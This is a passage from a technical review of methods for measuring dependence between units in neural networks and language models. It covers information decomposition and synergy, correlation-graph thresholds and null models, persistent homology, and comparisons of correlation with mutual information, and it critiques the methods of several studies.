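I(X₁, X₂; T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

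I(X₁; T) = R + U₁

I(X₂; T) = R + U₂

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) note in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* that I(X₁; T | X₂) equals U₁ + S. Conditioning on X₂ removes the redundant information and adds the synergistic information, so it can lower or raise the mutual information between X₁ and T.

There are three equations and four unknowns, so a researcher has to define one of the parts separately. Most definitions start with redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 19 approaches and no consensus on which is best. Some of the properties researchers want from a definition contradict each other, so no definition can have them all.

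The choice matters even in a simple case where the two sources are independent on/off units and the target is a copy of both. Williams and Beer's original measure, I_min, gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the sources share no information. Minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets R to the smaller of I(X₁; T) and I(X₂; T), also gives 1 bit. Halder and colleagues use a definition from Bertschinger and colleagues, which instead defines unique information as the lowest value of I(X₁; T | X₂) among all joint distributions that preserve each source's separate relationship with the target.

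| Target | Definition | Redundant | Unique to each source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of the sources | All three | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of both sources | I_min or MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of both sources | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The equations also imply that S = I(X₁, X₂; T) − I(X₁; T) − I(X₂; T) + R, so a definition that gives more redundancy also gives more synergy, by the same amount. MMI gives the highest redundancy, and therefore the highest synergy, that leaves both unique parts non-negative.

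Synergy depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the definition. If the two exclusive-or inputs are each on 10% of the time, each alone carries 0.21 bits about the target and both together carry 0.68. The synergy under MMI is then 0.47 bits, down from 1 bit when each input is on half of the time. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) finds the same pattern for interventions. When the inputs are on half of the time, the average output changes only if both are set. When they are on 10% of the time, setting one can change the average output by 0.8.

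The number of parts grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four and more than 7 million for six, so researchers usually decompose pairs and average the results. Hourican and colleagues instead compress all the other variables into a few categories that preserve information about the target, then treat this summary as the second source. Synergy made up 6% to 9% of the dependence between pairs in a depression questionnaire, but it was the largest part for 45% of source pairs in an empathy questionnaire. The same approach could compare one unit with the rest of its layer, but they have not tested it on neural networks.

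### Synergy between components of language models

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome. Their main evidence about the components of language models comes from *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which Rosas co-authored.

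Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave language models 60 short prompts, from grammar corrections to stories about forgiveness, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. At every token they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each attention head's output vector, giving one time series per head and prompt. For each pair of heads, they measured how much information the two current values give about the two next values. An extension of PID for time series splits this information into 16 parts, according to how the pair carries it before and after the step. They used the part that is synergistic at both steps and the part that is redundant at both. They averaged each part over all of a head's pairs, ranked the heads on each average, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

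Heads in the middle layers had the highest scores in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, while early and late layers were more redundant. The experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

These scores are relative, so some heads would rank as the most synergistic even if the model had almost no synergy. Riedl and Rosas note that the scores also cover only interactions between pairs of heads, not those that require three or more.

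The definition of redundancy is a more serious problem. The study's methods section gives I_min, while Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI. Under both definitions, a copy of two independent sources counts as partly synergistic, and Liardi and colleagues point out that two unrelated but individually predictable time series are such a case. If two heads are unrelated and each one's current norm gives 0.5 bits about its own next norm, then with the usual extension of MMI to time series, the 16 equations assign the pair 1 bit of synergy that persists across the step. A high score may therefore partly reflect norms that change slowly and independently. A researcher could check this by pairing each head's series with another head's series from a different prompt and subtracting the synergy that remains.

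Interventions give better evidence that the scores identify something important. Removing heads from highest to lowest score changed the models' token probabilities more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the top 25% of heads also lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random or redundant heads. However, high-scoring heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so comparing them with heads from the whole model cannot separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. Comparing high- and low-scoring heads within the same layer would do so.

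Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the more synergistic half gave accuracy about 1.4 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than updating a random half, and about 5.0 higher than updating the more redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning, there was no significant difference. Each condition had only five runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the advantage over random heads extends from roughly 0 to 2.8. The advantage over redundant heads is much clearer, but it has the same problem with depth.

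Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, measured dependence among groups of three heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. Using 500 mathematics problems, he reduced each head's output to the sequence of positions that received the most attention, then computed entropies for pairs and triples of heads. Every triple had a negative interaction value, which he interpreted as redundancy.

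These values look like a sampling artefact rather than real redundancy. In BERT's first layer, almost every pair of heads had a mutual information of about 6.215 nats, which is ln 500. With 500 samples, the plug-in estimate always gives this result when neither head repeats a value, even if the heads are independent. A triple of such heads would always get −6.215. The GPT-2 example that Bouchaffra reports, −5.403, fits the same explanation. One of its three heads has a lower entropy than the other two, and if those two never repeat a value, the result is minus the first head's entropy. Shuffling the problems separately for each head would test this, because it would remove real redundancy but not the artefact.

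In Bouchaffra's pruning experiment, removing the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. The scores combine only the entropies of single heads and the mutual information of pairs, so the experiment does not test triples of heads.

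## Turning pairwise values into a graph or groups

A dependence measure gives one value for every pair of units, which can mean hundreds of millions of values for a single network. To find structure in them, researchers usually treat the units as nodes of a graph, join the most strongly dependent pairs, and then look for groups or compute summary statistics. Each step requires a choice that can change the result. Graphs built from correlations also tend to look organised even when the underlying network is not.

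### What to do with the sign

Suppose one unit responds to dogs and another to cats, and their correlation is −0.7 on a dataset of only these two classes. Taking absolute values puts a strong edge between the two units, and they may end up in one group that distinguishes dogs from cats. Dropping negative values makes the units more likely to fall into separate groups, one for each animal.

Absolute values are useful for finding redundant units, because a correlation of −1 makes a unit as replaceable as a correlation of 1 does. Keeping only positive correlations is useful for finding units that are active together. *Functional Network* and Songdechakraiwut and Wu take absolute values, while *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (Horta, Tiddi and colleagues, 2021) keeps only positive correlations. Squaring the correlations preserves the order of their absolute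 values, so it selects the same strongest pairs. But it changes any statistic that uses edge weights, because a correlation of 0.9 then counts nine times as much as one of 0.3 instead of three times.

### Thresholds by value and by density

The simplest rule connects every pair whose value is above a fixed cut-off. For three image classifiers, Horta and colleagues computed Spearman correlations over test images, with hidden units and output classes as nodes. They chose a cut-off of 0.3 by trial and error, so that the edges were clearly positive and the graph did not break into pieces. The graphs are therefore connected because of the chosen cut-off, which means their connectedness is not a finding about the classifiers. Horta and colleagues report that classes that share many neurons in the graph account for most of the classifiers' mistakes.

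A fixed threshold has a clear meaning, but it gives fewer edges in a network whose correlations are weaker overall, and most graph statistics depend on the number of edges. Other researchers therefore fix the density, which is the share of all pairs that are joined by an edge. *Functional Network* starts with the maximum spanning tree, the set of edges with the highest total weight that connects all the neurons without forming a loop. It then adds the strongest remaining pairs until the graph reaches a chosen density, for example 2.5%. With 400 neurons this gives 1,995 edges, including the tree's 399, which are kept however weak they are.

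Fixing the density makes graphs easier to compare, but the same density may correspond to a correlation cut-off of 0.6 in one network and 0.05 in another. It also produces the chosen number of edges from any data, including pure noise, so a researcher should report the resulting cut-off.

### Why significance alone fails

Keeping only the statistically significant pairs can keep many unrelated pairs in a large layer. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs. If all the units were independent, about 419,000 pairs would pass a test at the 5% level.

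More data does not lower this number, and it also lets very weak correlations pass the test. With a million independent samples, the standard error of a correlation is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.002 passes even though it accounts for only four millionths of a unit's variance. Few pairs of units in a trained network are likely to be exactly independent, so with enough data almost every pair passes.

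Corrections for multiple testing deal with the false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of pairs, which limits the chance of even one false edge to 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure of 1995 instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those the researcher keeps. It works as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m pairs and sort them from smallest to largest.
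2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m.
3. Keep the first k pairs.

Suppose 1% of the 8.4 million pairs have a true correlation of 0.2, the others are independent, and the researcher has 1,000 independent samples.

| Rule | Smallest correlation that passes | Pairs kept | False edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, uncorrected | 0.06 | 499,000 | 415,000 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 0.11 | 88,000 | 4,400 |
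| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.18 | 60,000 | Almost none |

Without a correction, 83% of the edges are false. The Bonferroni correction removes the false edges but also misses more than a quarter of the true ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Tests on pairs that share a unit may not meet either condition. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows any dependence, but for this many pairs it divides the 5% level by about 16.5.

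None of these corrections excludes correlations that are real but tiny. To exclude them, the researcher needs an effect-size cut-off, the smallest correlation that matters for the question. If the cut-off is 0.1, or 1% of the variance, the test should show that a correlation exceeds 0.1, not just zero. With a million samples and a Bonferroni correction, an observed correlation of about 0.106 is enough to show this.

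The p-values in these procedures usually rely on a normal approximation, which fails for units with rare extreme values. To avoid it, the researcher can shuffle each unit's activations separately, as for mutual information, recompute every correlation, and count how many pass the cut-off. If 4,400 pairs pass in the shuffled data and 88,000 in the real data, about 5% of the real edges are probably false. For stricter control, the researcher can record the largest correlation in each of many shuffles and use a cut-off that only 5% of these maxima exceed.

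### Groups and graph statistics

Agglomerative clustering starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Spectral clustering, which Hod and colleagues tested by ablation, divides the graph using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from its edges. Community detection looks for groups with many edges inside them and few between them. The widely used Louvain algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of edges that fall inside groups minus the share expected in a random graph where each unit keeps its number of edges.

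The clustering coefficient and global efficiency describe the graph as a whole. A unit's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are joined to each other, and the graph's coefficient is the average over all units. Global efficiency is the average of 1/d over all pairs of units, where d is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. In a small-world graph, a unit's neighbours tend to be joined to each other, yet any two units are only a few edges apart.

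*Functional Network* computed these statistics at eight densities from 2.5% to 20%. At each density, networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had higher efficiency and lower clustering than networks without regularisation. Networks trained with dropout had lower efficiency and higher clustering than networks without regularisation. Because these differences held at all eight densities, they are unlikely to depend on one threshold.

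An edge in a correlation graph is not a connection, so a short path from A through B to C does not mean that any signal travels from A to C. The paper's conclusion that batch normalisation improves the transmission of information therefore does not follow.

### Correlation graphs are clustered by construction

If A is correlated with B and B with C, A and C are usually correlated too. One can picture each unit's activations, after subtracting their mean, as an arrow in a space with one dimension per sample. The correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, so if it holds for A–B and for B–C, the arrows of A and C are at most 74° apart and their correlation is at least 0.28. In general,

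r_AC ≥ r_AB × r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

If units A and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with unit B, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28, and it is 0.64 if they are related only through B. If the two correlations with B are 0.5, the minimum falls to −0.5, but the correlation between A and C is still 0.25 if they are related only through B. Two neighbours of a unit are therefore more likely to be joined in the graph than two units chosen at random.

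The effect can be large even in a layer with no organisation. Suppose a layer receives two independent signals with equal variance, and each of its many units adds them with weights cos θ and sin θ, where the angle θ is chosen at random for each unit. The correlation between two units is then the cosine of the difference between their angles. If a researcher joins the 25% of pairs with the highest correlations, each unit has edges to all units within 45° of it. Two randomly chosen neighbours of a unit are within 45° of each other three quarters of the time, so the clustering coefficient is 0.75.

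Researchers commonly compare such a value with those of random graphs in which each unit keeps its degree, or number of edges. To make one, they repeatedly pick two edges, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B. In the example, the randomised graph has a clustering coefficient of about 0.25. Using correlations makes a unit's neighbours more likely to be joined to each other, and the swaps remove this tendency, so the comparison shows only that the edges were not placed at random.

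The small-world index used by Huang and colleagues multiplies two ratios, the graph's clustering divided by that of the randomised graphs and its efficiency divided by theirs. For the two-signal example it is 3 × 0.83 = 2.5. More signals, mixed in random proportions, weaken the effect but do not remove it:

| Independent signals | Clustering at 25% density | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
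| 3 | 0.62 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

Modularity has the same weakness because it relies on the same kind of random graph. Cutting the circle of angles into four equal arcs puts 75% of the edges inside groups, compared with an expected 25%, for a modularity of 0.5. This is above 0.3, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for evidence of communities, even though the units are spread evenly and have no natural boundaries.

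This weakens the small-world result in *Functional Network*. The paper divided clustering by path length, each measured relative to an "equivalent random network", at a density of 2.5%. The values were between 3.0 and 5.0 for networks trained on handwritten digits or small photographs, and between 1.6 and 2.6 for those trained on pictures of clothing. Every value was above 1, so the paper concluded that the networks have a brain-like organisation. But 400 units that mix two signals at random would score roughly 3 to 4 at that density.

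A better null model here keeps the overall strength of dependence but randomises its arrangement. Shuffled activations are again unsuitable because they contain no dependence beyond chance. To build the null model, the researcher combines the eigenvalues of the observed correlation matrix, which give the variance along each of its main directions, with random directions. The researcher then rescales every unit to a variance of 1 and applies the original threshold to see how much clustering arises without any particular organisation.

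### Persistent homology removes the threshold

Songdechakraiwut and Wu object to thresholded graphs, including those in *Functional Network*, because changing the cut-off can change the graph substantially. They instead use persistent homology, which tracks how a graph's structure changes across all possible cut-offs.

Suppose four units have correlations of 0.9 (A–B), 0.8 (B–C), 0.7 (A–C), 0.4 (C–D), 0.3 (B–D) and 0.2 (A–D). A cut-off of 0.5 leaves a triangle and an isolated unit, D. A cut-off of 0.35 attaches D to the triangle. As the cut-off rises from zero, each edge removed either breaks a loop (at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7) or splits the graph into more pieces (at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9). The last three values are the edge weights of the maximum spanning tree.

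Each correlation therefore belongs to exactly one of two lists. For the 192 neurons in the digit networks, the list of splits has 191 values and the list of broken loops has 18,145. To compare two networks, Songdechakraiwut and Wu sort each list, match the values in order and combine the differences into a Wasserstein distance. The method can compare separately trained networks because the lists do not record which neurons each value came from.

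They tested the method on 80 networks per dataset, trained with four recipes: batch normalisation, dropout, a penalty on large weights, and no regularisation. Sorting the networks into four groups by these distances gave a purity of 0.78 for digits, 0.87 for clothing and 0.88 for photographs. Random groups would score about 0.35. Clustering the raw correlation matrices gave only 0.32 to 0.51, as expected when neurons are numbered arbitrarily.

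Older forms of persistent homology did better in some tests, scoring 0.85 on digits and 0.98 on photographs. At sorting graphs by image class, the new method came first in only 4 of 12 settings. Its clearest advantage is speed. It compares graphs with thousands of nodes and millions of edges in about a second, whereas the older methods are limited to a few hundred nodes.

These results do not show that avoiding a threshold helps, because none of the competing methods used a thresholded graph. *Functional Network* avoided thresholds in part of its analysis by counting the separate pieces and loops at every cut-off. These counts were enough to sort its networks correctly by type of regularisation.

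It is also unclear how much the arrangement of the edges contributed. The list of broken loops contains 99% of all the correlations, so the distance between two networks largely measures how much their correlations differ in overall strength. A researcher could test this by shuffling the correlations among the pairs within each graph. If the purity stayed the same, the strengths alone would explain the result.

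### Small-world structure and reasoning in language models

Huang and colleagues report that language models reason better if their attention-head graphs, built at 25% density, have a higher small-world index. They measured performance by the loss per answer token on DRE-Bench, a benchmark of abstract reasoning.

| Model | Loss, level 1 | Index, level 1 | Loss, level 2 | Index, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
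| Qwen3 14B | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.580 | 0.93 |

The two orders match exactly at both levels of difficulty, but they also match the order of model size. Comparing seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B avoids this problem because they share the same architecture. Between 8 billion and 300 billion training tokens, the index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 on level 1 and from 0.46 to 1.19 on level 2, while the loss fell at every step. Many other properties of a model also change steadily during training, so seven checkpoints from one run cannot show that the index has a particular connection to the loss. The reported standard deviations of the index across three seeds range from 0.12 to 0.88.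 If these are in the same units as the index, most of the differences between checkpoints are within the variation between seeds.

Huang and colleagues use a degree-preserving null model, citing a 2013 paper by Hosseini and Kesler on how the choice of null network influences small-world measures. An index of 1.8 is weak evidence of special organisation, because randomly mixing about ten signals produces 1.7. The comparison is approximate because heads output vectors, but heads have a similar tendency, since two that share most of their directions with a third share many with each other. A higher index could simply mean that the heads' activity varies along fewer independent directions.

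Induced clustering cannot explain the values below 1, which include all but the last Pythia checkpoint at both levels. By the usual criterion, these graphs are not small-world. One possible reason is that some heads have high scores with almost every other head, perhaps because their activity retains more directions. If half of the heads were all connected to each other for this reason and the rest had no edges, the density would be about 25%. No edges could be swapped, so the randomised graph would be identical to the original and the index would be exactly 1. Graphs near this extreme would have indices near 1 whatever the heads compute. A null model suited to these data would give each head a random mixture of the same signals with its original number of directions, then recompute all the scores.

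Huang and colleagues also scored individual heads after dividing each graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm. A head's core score is the share of its edge weight that stays within its own community. Its bridge score is high if the weight is spread over many communities. They measured a head's importance by how strongly a small change in its output affects the loss. In Llama 3.2 3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 37% of the rest.

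They then used these scores to decide where to prune, removing fewer weights from heads with high core and low bridge scores and from layers that contain many such heads. With 70% of the weights removed from Qwen3 8B, the perplexities for two standard pruning methods were:

| How the pruning is distributed | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 71.1 | 30.1 |
| By head scores only | 97.6 | 40.1 |
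| By layer scores only | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| By both | 52.6 | 20.1 |

Using both scores gave the best results, and across all six models it beat two existing ways of distributing the pruning. Graphs built from three other benchmarks worked about equally well. But head scores alone did worse than pruning evenly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they identify the heads that matter most. The layer scores may work because they happen to protect layers at certain depths. Shuffling the scores among the heads of each layer, and separately among the layers, would show whether the graph contributes anything beyond an uneven distribution.

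### Components and modules instead of edges

Some methods find groups directly from the activation matrix, without building a graph. Independent component analysis (ICA) treats the matrix as a sum of components, each with a time course over the tokens and a map of weights over the neurons. The spatial version, common in brain imaging, makes the maps as statistically independent of each other as possible. A neuron can have a large weight in several maps, whereas most clustering methods put it in only one group. At most one component can be normally distributed, because rotating independent normal components of equal variance produces components that are just as independent, so the solution would not be unique.

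In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use ICA to test whether one language model derives from another. They run both models on ten texts and extract 64 components from the output of one transformer block in each model. For each component, they average the activations of the neurons with the largest weights, which gives one value per token. They then compute Spearman's coefficient between every component of one model and every component of the other, average each coefficient over the texts, and report the largest of the 64 × 64 averages.

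Llama 2 7B scored 0.95 with its own chat version. The chat version scored 0.83 with Llemma, a Llama 2 derivative trained on another 700 billion tokens, but only 0.30 and 0.21 with two models of the same architecture trained from scratch on other data. The gap between related and unrelated models was smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 0.46 with the 1.5B model from its own family and 0.38 with the unrelated Llama 3 8B.

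Taking the largest of 4,096 values inflates the score. If each text provides the equivalent of 30 independent tokens, unrelated components would reach about 0.2 by chance. Pairing each text in one model with a different text in the other would give the right baseline. The score also depends on a single pair of components, so it can be used to identify a shared origin but not to show that the two models are organised alike. Liu and colleagues make only the claim about origin in their tests, with reasonably good evidence.

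In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) group neurons and input texts at the same time, assigning each neuron and each text to one of K modules. They standardise each neuron's activations and average the absolute values over each text, so a neuron far below its mean counts as much as one far above it. Their algorithm tries to maximise the average activation of neurons on texts in their own module, multiplied by a term that rewards modules of similar size. It moves neurons one at a time to whichever module most improves this objective, does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

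They applied this to three Qwen2.5 models with K between 5 and 20, and it beat k-means, spectral clustering and three other methods on the objective, as expected, since the other methods do not optimise it. A fairer test used the average activation of each module to predict a text's category, such as mathematics or translation. With logistic regression, its accuracy exceeded that of the best alternative in every setting, by 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In the 7B model with 15 modules, it was 82%, compared with 79% for k-means. Random groups of neurons would be another useful baseline, since averages over any 15 large groups contain some information about the topic.

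Yu and colleagues call the modules "decoupled", but the method itself prevents them from overlapping. The algorithm also optimises for the pattern in their heat map, where each module's neurons are most active on its own texts, and some of this pattern would appear even in noise. Fitting the modules on half of the texts and drawing the heat map from the other half would remove this bias.

Both methods require the researcher to choose the number of groups in advance. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) cluster sparse-autoencoder features by their responses to a wide range of tasks, trying every multiple of 10 from 10 to 300 groups. They choose the number partly by the gap statistic, which compares how compact the groups are with how compact they would be in reference data without clusters. The rest of the criterion comes from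 language-model ratings of how well a description fits each group and how much the descriptions overlap.

For Gemma 2 2B, the combined score peaked at 270 groups, close to the largest number tested. The gap statistic supplies only 40% of the score, so the peak at 270 partly reflects how easy the groups are to describe. Before clustering, Sun and colleagues removed features active on fewer than 3% of sentences, which excludes the rare and specific features that sparse autoencoders are often used to find.

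## Do different measures give the same answer?

A graph of units can change when a researcher uses a different measure to define its edges. The few studies that have applied several measures to the same activations suggest that the most similar pairs and the coarsest groups often stay the same across measures. There is less reason to expect this of weaker links and sparse units.

### Matching units by correlation and by mutual information

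In 2015, Li and colleagues made an early comparison of correlation and mutual information, using four image classifiers that were modelled on AlexNet and differed only in their starting weights. They first matched each unit with its most correlated unit in another network, allowing several units to share a partner. They also made one-to-one matches that maximised the total correlation. In the first layer, correlations with the best partner ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. When they repeated the matching with mutual information, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same. They concluded that correlation was adequate and that changing the measure would not alter their findings qualitatively.

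The eight best pairs involve only about 8% of the first layer's 96 channels, so they answer only a small part of the question. Units with a correlation near 1 are almost copies of each other, and nearly any measure would rank them first. The researchers also looked at the worst matches, but compared them qualitatively. Disagreement is more likely in the middle of the ranking, where several candidates have similar scores. The share of all 96 channels that keep the same best partner under both measures would be more informative. It would be about 1% if the two measures ranked partners independently.

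Mutual information and signed correlation also treat units with opposite responses differently. If a unit in one network outputs ReLU(z) and a unit in the other outputs ReLU(−z), they share 1 bit of information, as much as a jointly normal pair with a correlation of 0.87. Matching by mutual information could therefore pair them, whereas signed correlation would rank them near the bottom of the possible matches.

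Gurnee et al. and Dravid et al. later used correlation to match neurons in language models. The activations of these neurons can be strongly skewed, so a check on the first layer of an image classifier gives little assurance about them.

Linear and nonlinear measures agree to some extent on the order in which whole layers develop, but this agreement does not extend to individual units. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) used a kernel-based estimate of mutual information to compare two image classifiers during training with their final versions. The results suggest that training progresses from the early layers to the later ones, which is consistent with earlier work based on CCA.

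### Measures that can hardly disagree

Agreement between two measures is informative only if they could have disagreed. Some studies calculate what they call mutual information from correlations. *Layer-wise Model Pruning based on Mutual Information* (2021) assumes that neuron values are jointly normal, so its result depends only on their variances and correlations. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026), which studies the feedforward layers of language models, takes the correlation between two channels' contributions to the loss, sets negative values to zero, and applies the mutual information formula for normal variables. It presents the score as a stand-in that takes little compute and does not claim that the contributions are normal. The formula gives higher scores for stronger positive correlations, so the score ranks positively correlated pairs exactly as correlation does.

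*INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding living neurons that respond to particular behaviours, replaces each value with its rank, converts the ranks to a normal distribution, and applies the formula for normally distributed variables. This avoids choosing bins, but for two continuous signals the result is a function of a rank-based correlation, so it misses a parabolic relationship just as Spearman's coefficient does.

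Mutual information computed from counts can give nearly the same answer as correlation. *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic* (Marinescu, 2026) shows that the second-order term of mutual information is the chi-square statistic, up to a scale factor. For two on/off units, chi-square equals nφ², where n is the number of samples and φ is the phi coefficient. Their mutual information is therefore about φ²/2 nats, so both measures should rank weakly dependent pairs alike.

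The approximation requires every joint frequency to be close to the one that independence predicts, which is often not the case for sparse units. Phi and mutual information can then rank pairs in opposite orders. The earlier pair of units, which each fire on 1% of samples, has a phi of 0.12 and mutual information of 0.0033 bits. Two units that each fire on half of the samples and have a lower phi of 0.08 have higher mutual information, 0.0046 bits.

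### Co-occurrence measures on sparse-autoencoder features

Li, Michaud and colleagues compared phi, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and simple matching on one sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each measure, they scored every pair of features on 50,000 documents, then grouped the features by spectral clustering.

They then tested how well each set of groups matched the features' directions in activation space. In one test, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which is about zero for chance agreement. In the other, they trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's group from its direction and measured its accuracy on a held-out 20% of the features.

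Phi did best on both tests. The paper shows its lead in a chart but gives no numerical margin in the text. It also reports differences of 954 and 74 standard deviations between the phi-based groups and randomised controls. These are strong evidence that the match with geometry is real, but they do not show how far phi leads the other measures. All five measures found a group of features for code and mathematics, so that division did not depend on the choice of measure.

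Phi probably did best because it corrects for how often each feature fires, whereas simple matching and overlap may group features partly by frequency. Even Jaccard and Dice, which rank pairs identically, can produce different groups, because spectral clustering uses the scores, not just their order.

Geometry is also not an independent standard, because features with similar directions respond to similar activation vectors and so should tend to fire together. Li, Michaud and colleagues confirm that features with more similar directions have higher phi coefficients, though less clearly in the model's first layer. The tests therefore favour measures that resemble similarity of direction, and phi may not be the best measure for other purposes.

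In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) computed four measures for about 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. Two were Pearson's r and Jaccard similarity. The third, sufficiency, is the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later feature also fires. The fourth, necessity, is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier feature also fires. The last three are linked:

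1/Jaccard = 1/necessity + 1/sufficiency − 1

Jaccard is high only if both necessity and sufficiency are high. Balcells and colleagues first looked for features with a close counterpart in the next layer, meaning an r of at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in later layers.

Sufficiency revealed relationships that this standard can exclude. A layer-1 feature for the word "Life" had two neighbours in layer 0, each with a sufficiency of at least 0.999. One responded to organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". Suppose two such neighbours each have a sufficiency of 1, are equally common, never fire together, and account for all of the later feature's firings. Each then has a necessity and a Jaccard similarity of only 0.5. If the features are rare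 and always fire equally strongly, r is about 0.71. The later feature would count as new, although the earlier layer completely determines when it fires.

### Pruning with different measures

Researchers can compare measures by pruning the units that each one selects and testing the remaining networks. Huang, Song and Pao (2024) did this in *Large Language Model Pruning* with BERT-tiny, a language model with two transformer layers and 512 feedforward neurons in each. Their algorithm treats neurons with high mutual information as redundant and removes all but one, without retraining. They then replaced mutual information with Pearson's r in the same algorithm. At high compression, mutual information gave better results on four of five language tasks. The exception was STS-B, in which the model rates the similarity of two sentences.

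Huang, Song and Pao attribute this to mutual information's ability to capture nonlinear relationships. Other results in the paper make that explanation less certain. When they cut the model's computation to 40%, their method beat random pruning by at most about two points on four of the tasks. The gap was large only on QNLI, a question-answering task, where their method scored 77.2% and random pruning scored 67.2%. If random pruning does almost as well, one measure has little room to beat another.

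They also estimated mutual information from only 1% of each task's training examples, about 37 sentence pairs for the smallest task. Using more of the data, up to the full set, made little difference except on STS-B. Precise estimates of mutual information therefore seem unnecessary, so they are less likely to explain its advantage over r. Mutual information also ignores sign, so comparing it with the absolute value of r would help show whether nonlinearity mattered.

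Wisell and Sekeh (2024), in *Ghost-Connect Net*, tried both Pearson's r and cosine similarity as guides for pruning image classifiers. They measured the similarity of channels in consecutive layers, pruned the weakest links, and removed the corresponding weights from the classifier. With 20% of its weights removed, one classifier was 93.10% accurate on a standard set of small photographs when r guided the pruning, and 93.15% accurate when the same pruning method was used without guidance. This difference is so small that the test can hardly show whether r or cosine similarity is the better guide.

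Correlation and cosine similarity can differ greatly, because cosine similarity does not subtract the mean. Suppose two independent filters each have a mean of 0.128 and a standard deviation of 0.048, like the classifier filter in one of Chouman and colleagues' sample records. Their correlation is 0, but their cosine similarity is 0.88. The difference nearly disappears for sparse units. Two independent units that each output 1 on 1% of samples and 0 otherwise have a cosine similarity of 0.01.

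### Evidence from clinical and brain data

The largest comparison here used data from outside neural networks. Hourican and colleagues computed Pearson's r, Spearman's coefficient, and mutual information (with eight equal-frequency bins) for 32,889 pairs of variables from 80 clinical and psychometric datasets. They tested significance by permutation, with a false discovery rate of 5%. Fewer than 1% of significant pairs were significant by only one of the two correlation measures. Fewer pairs were significant by mutual information (30,467) than by either correlation measure, and only 193 of these (0.6%) were significant by neither. Hourican and colleagues attribute the lower count to information lost in discretisation, and conclude that correlation misses few nonlinear relationships in such data.

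The range of relationships that binned mutual information can detect probably reduces its sensitivity more than discretisation does. Eight bins lose only about a tenth of the information in a weakly correlated normal pair. Multiplying the mutual information (in nats) by twice the number of samples gives the G statistic. For independent variables with eight bins each, G averages about 49 and exceeds 66 in 5% of cases. With 1,000 samples, a normal pair needs a correlation of about 0.14 for its average G to reach 66, whereas r is significant from about 0.06.

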